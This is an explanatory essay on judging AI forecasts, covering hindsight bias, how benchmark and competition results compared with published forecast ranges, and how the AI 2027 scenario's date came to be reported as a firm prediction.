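Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, using four events, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who didn't know the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The average probability given to a British victory was 34% without the final sentence and 57% with it. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave great weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after defeats, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won considered it much less relevant.

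Some of the change in the first experiment could have been reasonable, because the result of a war can teach people something about the two armies. But in a follow-up experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reproduced the follow-up experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect. But *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers that discuss the bias, so the case for it extends beyond Fischhoff's experiments, though its size is less certain.

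Fischhoff found that learning an outcome roughly doubled its odds in people's minds. If the same happened to a reader after the milestone arrived by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's 27% would feel like 43%, and the surprisal would shrink from 1.9 bits to 1.2. Forecasters who gave low probabilities would then look more foolish than they should. According to the abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias makes no discernible difference, but helping them reconstruct what they thought beforehand might. A dated forecast can help with that reconstruction, as long as the reader looks it up before judging the result.

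Paying attention only to striking news can make an accurate forecaster look wrong. Suppose she gives each of 40 milestones a 5% chance of arriving this year, and two of them arrive. That is 5% of the list, the rate she predicted. But newspapers report the two that arrived, and a reader who checks only those forecasts may conclude that she was badly wrong twice. To judge her fairly, the reader has to choose the list of forecasts before knowing which ones will make the news.

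Many people also treat any probability below 50% as a prediction that the event won't happen. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. An eruption would carry 2.3 bits of surprise, only slightly more than two heads in a row. But the mayor has rounded 20% down to zero, so he would think the experts were wrong.

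The same rounding would make an arrival by the end of 2028 seem to refute Kokotajlo's forecast, though he gave it a slightly better chance than drawing a spade from a full pack of cards. The rounding becomes more misleading as the number of forecasts grows. If five independent events each have a 27% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 79%, so a reader who has dismissed all five will probably be surprised.

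## Where did AI results fall within the ranges forecast for them?

Many forecasts made since 2021 about AI progress have now resolved. In 2022, language models scored higher on two tests than almost any result forecasters had allowed for. By 2025, most test scores fell within forecasters' ranges, and one was clearly lower than expected. But AI companies earned almost twice the median forecast.

### A maths score that came three years early

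In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. MATH contains competition maths problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The third benchmark tests whether AI can recognise what happens in videos, and the fourth whether it can classify pictures that someone has altered to fool it. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results:

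| Benchmark | Central forecast | Result | Position in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | High, but inside the interval |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | Low, but inside the interval |

If the intervals left a 5% chance on each side, the forecasters gave the MATH and MMLU results at most a 5% chance each, or at least 4.3 bits of surprisal. If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more of the four results would fall outside their intervals only about 5% of the time.

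The forecasters' central estimate was that the best score on MATH wouldn't pass 50% until June 2025. Google's model Minerva passed it about three years earlier, on the day the forecast for 2022 resolved. If Minerva's result had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked a little too optimistic.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prize money was only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. So he also looked at a forecast he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a good record that used a tool without that limit. The 50.3% score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, four years later. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, hadn't made his MATH forecast as wide as Hypermind allowed, and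 he thought the result was very likely above his 95th percentile. The website's limit may explain some of the miss on MMLU, but it doesn't explain the miss on MATH.

Lifland afterwards forecast that AGI would arrive sooner. His median forecast moved from 2060 in 2021 to about 2050 in July 2022, according to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' views. The probability he gave to AGI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%.

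In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the forecasts he had published for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had.

The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU again, with GPT-4's score far outside their range. The score was extremely improbable under their forecast but unsurprising under Steinhardt's, although they could read the same papers and had a month longer than he did. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

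Two good results don't prove much, so Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had expected most of the improvement on MMLU to come from larger models, and it did. For MATH, he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. He attributed the largest part of the gain to training a model on its own step-by-step solutions, which he hadn't specifically predicted.

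### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued with Yudkowsky in November 2021 about how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They recorded their forecasts early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

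In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the announcement, which describes two exam sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The surprisals below are arithmetic on the published probabilities:

| Forecaster in 2022 | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprisal of the result |
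|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Tournament AI experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Yudkowsky | More than 16% | Less than 2.6 bits |

None of these forecasts shows that its author expected the medal. Yudkowsky's "more than 16%" is only a minimum, so his exact surprisal is unknown. The result favours him over Christiano by at least 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky at least a two-thirds chance of having the better view of the question.

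Even this comparison depends on what each forecaster meant. Yudkowsky was talking about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the competition. In a comment reproduced on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano says he first gave a probability of less than 4% for the end of 2025, then raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal cut-offs.

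Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Cotra noted in January 2026 that the systems that reached gold level in 2025 all failed on problem 6, which is usually the hardest. The 2025 competition therefore produced one result that Christiano had thought unlikely and another that he had thought 96% likely. Several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

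Christiano had said in advance how far an AI gold medal would move him. He thought it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, so by conservation of expected evidence he should have planned to lower that probability by about 1.3 points if no AI won one. Anyone can compare his later forecasts with these numbers. Most people who said the medal had changed their minds hadn't said beforehand how much it would, so their forecasts can't be checked this way.

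### The same tournament on other questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the results on three language-model benchmarks. One of these, QuALITY, tests understanding of long texts. The tournament put 172 questions to 169 people, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

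| Benchmark | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, the MATH result fell at the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th. The experts' forecasts were too low but not badly wrong. Some experts may have had an advantage, because Minerva came out near the deadline for the first round. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved.

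Experts had an advantage in part of the tournament, but superforecasters and people forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Those rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that then didn't happen, so their success doesn't show that they would work for AI.

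The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. The Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on these short-range questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the results don't show whose long-range views to trust.

### A survey fixed in advance

At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people in a survey to predict AI progress in 2025. Of the 421 who responded, half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey predictions with what happened. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of these contained the result.

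| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
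| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the share beside it may refer to the older number.)

On average, about 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. That is much better than Hypermind's record in 2022, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters were well calibrated. Each row tests more than a hundred people against a single outcome, so the table contains only seven results. Only about two in five of those who answered a question gave a usable interval for it, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

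The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and the best claimed score rose from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% above it. Some later forecasters may have unknowingly compared different tests, because OpenAI had measured o3 itself and Epoch AI's own highest figure for the model was 18.7%.

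Forecasters were too low on Cybench partly because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing good hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified partly because companies competed so hard on it. Epoch AI thought only 5 to 10% of the benchmark's questions were faulty, so it doubted that these had kept scores near 80%. But an OpenAI audit released in February 2026 found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct answers. The problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the benchmark, so some of the shortfall may have come from the test rather than the models.

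Revenue was the largest miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, and the median forecast was 3.4 times that, or about $16 billion. But the starting figure was several months old, and Epoch AI estimates that revenue was $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, by nearly five times in a year.

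Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three increases happened. Epoch AI treats the 30% forecast as an underestimate and asks what went wrong, but an event with a 30% chance is more likely than getting two heads in a row. The result alone is weak evidence that the forecast was mistaken, though some of the forecasters' reasons were wrong, such as their doubt that AI could help non-experts much.

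### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

The AI 2027 scenario made predictions about 2025, which its authors checked in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They divided actual progress by predicted progress, so a score of 1 meant events were exactly on schedule. Average progress across categories was 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

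The averages depend on how the predictions are grouped. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors prefer to average the categories, because seven of the predictions concerned computing power and they think other measures track progress better. Neither average gives a percentile, because the scenario was one detailed path with no interval around each number. Comparing results with that path can show that progress was slower, but not how surprising that was.

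The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where AI 2027 predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the leading company was 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, while the scenario's authors put the real gap at no more than two months.

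The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how useful AI already was in early 2025. The actual rate of improvement may have been closer to the prediction than the score implies.

The same result can count as slow or on time, depending on which version of a forecast it is compared with. One forecast was published with a graph of 80% time horizons that contained a mistake. Real progress was well behind the curve on that graph, at 0.66 times its pace. But it was slightly ahead of a central path from the forecast's model, at 1.04 times the pace of that path, which reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

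People who had worked on the scenario still did well in the AI Digest survey. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and 8th among the 138 who answered before o3. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same overall as those who expected it later, so accuracy in predicting the next year's test results was little guide to whose long-range forecast was better.

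### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra took part in the same survey. When she reviewed her forecasts, she found that they had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and much too low on revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts, including one for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours.

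In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This was still below Cotra's 20th percentile, but her forecast was for December. An increase from just under five hours to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 had apparently happened within weeks. By early March Cotra, who had joined METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

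In an informal poll, METR staff gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR recorded "at least 16 hours" in May. If that counts as exceeding 16 hours, the result carries 0.6 bits of surprisal, so it shouldn't have surprised the staff much. It came more than seven months before the deadline, but a single probability for the end of the year doesn't show how likely they thought it was by May.

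The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026, and METR recorded 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach the panel's median about 16 days later. The same panel's median for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% for 2026, and GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

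Medians alone don't show how surprising either result was. A score of 33% could be at the 60th percentile of a typical expert's forecast or at the 99th. It is also only 5 problems out of 15. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get at least five right about 5% of the time, and when many models take the test, it is more likely that at least one will get such a lucky score.

Cotra's January list also contained ten tasks for AI. She thought five were each about 80% likely to be done by the end of the year, and the other five about 20% likely. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Of the likelier five, AI had clearly done two (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest IMO problem) and probably a third (making a simple visual novel). It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's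 birthday party, and she found no convincing example of a coherent four-minute film made from one paragraph of instructions. Of the less likely five, AI had arguably done one, producing mathematics fit for a top journal, though it may not have written the paper itself.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't show that. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by August. A task with an 80% chance of being reached by December has a 62% chance of being reached by August, if the monthly chance stays constant until it is reached. On that assumption, she should have expected AI to reach about three of the five likelier tasks by August, and it had reached three. If she had expected most of them to be reached late in the year, as AI improved, then three by August would be early. She also points out that she chose tasks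 that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

### When the measurement gives out

METR's time horizons have become much harder to interpret since AI became too capable for the tasks used to estimate them. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra reports that the collection used for Opus 4.6 had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is hardly an improvement on the previous record, and the top is far above Cotra's 80th percentile for December.

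The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is even more uncertain. METR gives three values for it: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, which would take a year and a half at one doubling every four months.

For Cotra's January forecast, using 11.3 hours would leave the record unchanged, since METR had already recorded at least 16 hours for another model. Using either of the other values would put the record above her 80th percentile. No scoring rule can determine which value to use. But Cotra had described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, so she gave this kind of problem about a one-in-five chance.

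Other forecasts were difficult or impossible to compare with results. The AI Digest survey asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. The final RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro and covered only five of the seven problems. Newer models from two other companies might have done better, but they weren't tested.

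### Why the early misses went the same way

Some of the early forecasters may have been overconfident. Steinhardt noticed that the tournament's AI experts had almost the same median as he did for MATH in 2024, but a lower 95th percentile. He thought this was because he had practised calibration more. However, narrow intervals cause misses in both directions, so they can't explain why MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the IMO all came out high.

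Underestimated trends explain more of the misses. In 2021 hardly anyone had tried to make a language model good at the MATH benchmark, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post suggested looking at how scores on other new benchmarks had grown, and pointed to Lambada, where the best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year. Looking at such cases would have given forecasters a reason to use much wider ranges.

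The trend may also speed up. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about three and a half months. At the faster rate, someone who expected two doublings in 14 months would have seen four.

Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines, which compared AI with biological brains, had a similar problem. A comment on the AI 2027 grading post quotes a retrospective which found that the model was close on spending and the price of computing power. But it assumed that better algorithms would bring gains of 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. The low estimate came mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. Several smaller errors lowered the estimate further.

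The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in two technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

The four early misses on AI may also be largely one mistake, because better language models raise scores on the three benchmarks and the IMO at once. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence against them. If the results always came together, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. The AI experts' advantage shrinks in the same way, from a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 if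 the results are independent to about 4 to 1 if the IMO result stands for all of them.

The examples people remember are also a biased sample, because they recall MATH in 2022 and forget the video benchmark that went roughly as expected. The AI Digest survey fixed its questions in advance, and some results came in above the median forecasts and others below. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* covers a larger set of AI questions, on which the community's Brier score was 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The Metaculus forecasters therefore knew something about AI progress, though according to the analysis there was too little data to tell whether their probabilities were well calibrated.

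## How did the AI 2027 forecasts come to be reported as a prediction for 2027?

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. None of its authors was confident in that date. In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo, the lead author, had delayed his forecast, but they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of figure in the new one. The authors had moved their dates later, and the delay the newspapers reported was about the right size by coincidence.

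### What the authors believed in April 2025

The scenario turns on the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The timelines forecast that accompanied AI 2027 gave these dates for it:

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
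| Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Of these people, only Lifland also helped write the scenario. Everyone who helped write it considered roughly 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, and gave at least a 20% chance of arrival by then. Kokotajlo's median was early 2028. He gave nearly a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, so even he thought it slightly more likely than not that the year would end without a superhuman coder. His median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

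The year in the title came from an older forecast. Lifland explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the first draft dates from early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling had convinced him. By then, moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, and he still considered 2027 the single most likely year.

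The authors disclosed this in the scenario's first footnote. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, said so more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is only about a one-in-five chance that events move faster.

Readers who skipped the footnote could easily get a different impression. The scenario's front page calls the story "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like, and Manuel copied the page into a forum post with Kokotajlo's permission. Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on the podcast Interesting Times by saying that, according to the forecast, "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The word "may" kept this accurate, but a listener couldn't tell whether it meant 10% or 90%.

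### How wide the forecasts really were

The 80% intervals look wide enough to cover almost anything, but the models behind them relied on an assumption that nobody could test. One model extended METR's time horizon from 15 minutes, at 80% success, to the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median for that length was 10 years, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. He thought it equally likely, at 45% each, that every doubling of the horizon would take the same time or that each would take 10% less time than the one before. (The last 10% went to doublings that get slower.)

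That choice largely determines how much the enormous range matters. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, his central estimate, and every later doubling takes just as long, raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 delays the superhuman coder by about 31 months. If the doublings instead keep getting shorter, the same increase adds only about four months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the requirement. Neither figure includes the effects of the model's other parts, such as AI speeding up AI research.

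An outside critic called the shape of the curve arbitrary. Lifland largely agreed, though he found the critic's alternative less plausible. When he revised this model in May 2025 after feedback, its interval went from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052. His overall forecast had already allowed for such mistakes. Its interval ended in 2050 at publication, and the forecast's authors changed that to "after 2050" four days later. The authors' own intervals were therefore a better guide to their uncertainty than either model's output.

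### The announced delay

At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo's group published a new model. The Guardian's article about it, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described "about a three-year delay" and also gave 2034. The trade site TechCentral.ie repeated the comparison and changed the date of human extinction in one of AI 2027's endings from mid-2030 to "the mid-2030s".

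The AI Futures Project published a correction on 27 January. The 2027 in these comparisons was a mode (the single most likely year), whereas the new dates came from one run of the model with every parameter set to its median value. That run used Lifland's parameters, which the group's website displayed by default, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland has long expected AGI later than Kokotajlo does. The reported delay therefore combined any real change in their forecasts with differences between the two statistics and between the two forecasters. The Washington Post also made the simpler mistake of comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

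The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode very prominently. It switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

The journalists had much of the information they needed. The Guardian and The Independent described 2027 as the "most likely" year, and the Guardian added that some of the team had longer timelines. Both also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", so the timelines had not simply moved from 2027 to the 2030s. The Independent presented the remark as his explanation of the December model, although he had posted it in November.

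The correction says the Guardian implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. This criticism is only partly fair, because the article includes a caveat. But it opens by saying that autonomous coding will take longer "than he initially predicted", and a reader who stopped there would have missed the caveat.

### What had really changed

The AI Futures Project also published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI:

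| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The milestone varies somewhat between these forecasts. Lifland's 2060 forecast was for transformative AI. In late 2023 Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and his April 2025 figure was for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. His earliest dates are even rougher. The group inferred a median of about 2050 for early 2020 from the 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. By November 2020 he put the "point of no return" at 2030, so his forecast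 may have shifted more in that year than in all the years since.

If "2028" means the middle of 2028, as the group assumes in its graph, Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Lifland's shifted by about three and a half years. The Independent's "three-year delay" is between these, although the newspaper couldn't have worked this out from the numbers it compared. The year Kokotajlo considered most likely changed much less, from roughly 2027 to 2028.

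Some of the change in the medians reflects only the passage of time. If the chance of AGI arriving in the next month stayed constant, nine months without AGI would move a median nine months later. The rest of the change came from forecasters revising their views, partly because they fixed mistakes. A bug in the original code exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, which made the median from one of the two models about nine months too early. Lifland attributes his move in July 2025 to corrections to the model and to "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

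The medians then moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The Automated Coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo expects it well before AGI. A newspaper that compared his January median for AGI, December 2030, with his April median for the Automated Coder would report a shift of two and a half years, when his forecast for the Automated Coder had moved by about a year and a half.

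FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows the same reversal. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved towards FutureSearch's later date during 2025, before Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" in early 2026. FutureSearch has a stake in this comparison, since its own forecast was the latest of the group, but the direction of these changes matches the authors' account.

The AI Futures Project's latest update, from August 2026, moved the dates slightly earlier again. It added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current uplift is 2. He thinks the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 is doubling every five months, and he expects the Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20. That excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which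 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

He was struck that the two new methods gave similar dates to the old one, which was based on time horizons, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had applied each method. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing its parameters, but admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

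### Why a story made of likely steps runs fast

A story in which every step takes its most likely time will usually move faster than its author expects events to. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, each with two hurdles, one after the other. Each hurdle has a constant hazard and takes a year on average. The length of a stage then follows a gamma distribution with shape 2. Its probability density at t years is t × e^(−t), which is highest at one year.

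A writer who gives every stage its most likely length will therefore tell a three-year story. But the three stages together contain six hurdles, and their total length follows a gamma distribution with shape 6:

| | One stage | All three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely length | 1 year | 5 years |
| Median length | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Mean length | 2 years | 6 years |

There is an 8% chance that all three stages will be over within three years. A stage can be at most a year shorter than its most likely length, but it can be many years longer, so early finishes don't offset late ones. The story contains no overruns because no particular overrun is likely.

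*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, anticipated the effect. The reviewer wrote that humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the single most likely story, but around 2030 or 2031 in the median story. The reviewer predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because some unlikely event it left out had happened.

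Lifland gives a similar reason in the AXRP interview. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%. Lifland thinks the scenario should probably have contained more of these events, though that would have given critics more improbable details to attack. Dramatic events can also speed AI up, so leaving them out doesn't always make a story too fast.

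This explains only part of the scenario's speed. The authors started from Kokotajlo's median and wrote a story to fit it, rather than adding up the most likely duration of each step. After his median moved, 2027 was still close to the mode of their forecasts for the whole process. That mode corresponds to the five years in the example, not the three.

### Why median parameters don't give a median date

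The same arithmetic affects the number that newspapers took from the new model. To produce a full forecast, a computer runs the model many times, each time drawing a random value for each parameter from its range, and the median of the resulting arrival dates is the model's median. The number on the website came from a single run with every parameter set to its median. In the three-stage example, such a run gives each stage 1.68 years and finishes after 5.0 years, but the median of many random runs is 5.7 years.

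One of the original AI 2027 models added up seven gaps between an AI that does very well on a benchmark and a superhuman coder. Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to 42.5 months of progress at the pace of 2024. His estimate for each gap had a long right tail. For example, his median for learning to work without outside feedback was 6 months, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. Because of these tails, the median total would be longer than 42.5 months if the gaps varied independently. The model was built on the assumption that long gaps tend to occur together, which brings the median total closer to 42.5 months. It would be exactly 42.5 months if the gaps were perfectly correlated.

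The December 2025 model is more complicated, but its forecasts are skewed too. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, so a forecast that moves later also tends to spread out.

In January 2026, Lifland said that his median for AGI was January 2035, a year and a half earlier than his model's output, which would be mid-2036. But the run that newspapers quoted reached superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, in 2034. If by "output" he meant the median of the random runs, the quoted run was at least a year and a half faster than the model's median. The newspapers would then have understated the delay in Lifland's model while overstating Kokotajlo's.

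### Was 2027 a fair choice?

Critics objected that the authors had given their warning a date they themselves thought was probably too early. Kokotajlo put the chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder at a little over 50%, and the other authors put it at up to 80%. If 2027 does end without one, people who know only the title may dismiss both the authors and the danger, even if the milestone arrives in 2029. Some critics suggested setting the story in 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's, which would also have kept it relevant for longer. Others thought it misleading to set such a precise story in a year when the authors didn't expect it to happen.

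The authors replied that they all considered 2027 plausible and had said openly that their medians were later. Lifland thinks a scenario can fairly use the most likely year if that year falls between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are transparent about it. The end of 2027 falls within that range for every author. A danger with a one-in-five chance of arriving within three years is also worth a warning, and a scenario set at the median would not show it arriving that early.

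They also wanted a concrete story. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that a detailed story gives people something definite to dispute or build on, and that more people will finish it than would finish an abstract argument. AI 2027 has two endings partly so that readers wouldn't think its authors were surer of one outcome than they were. But Lifland has conceded that it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his median and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of the difference between a mode and a median.

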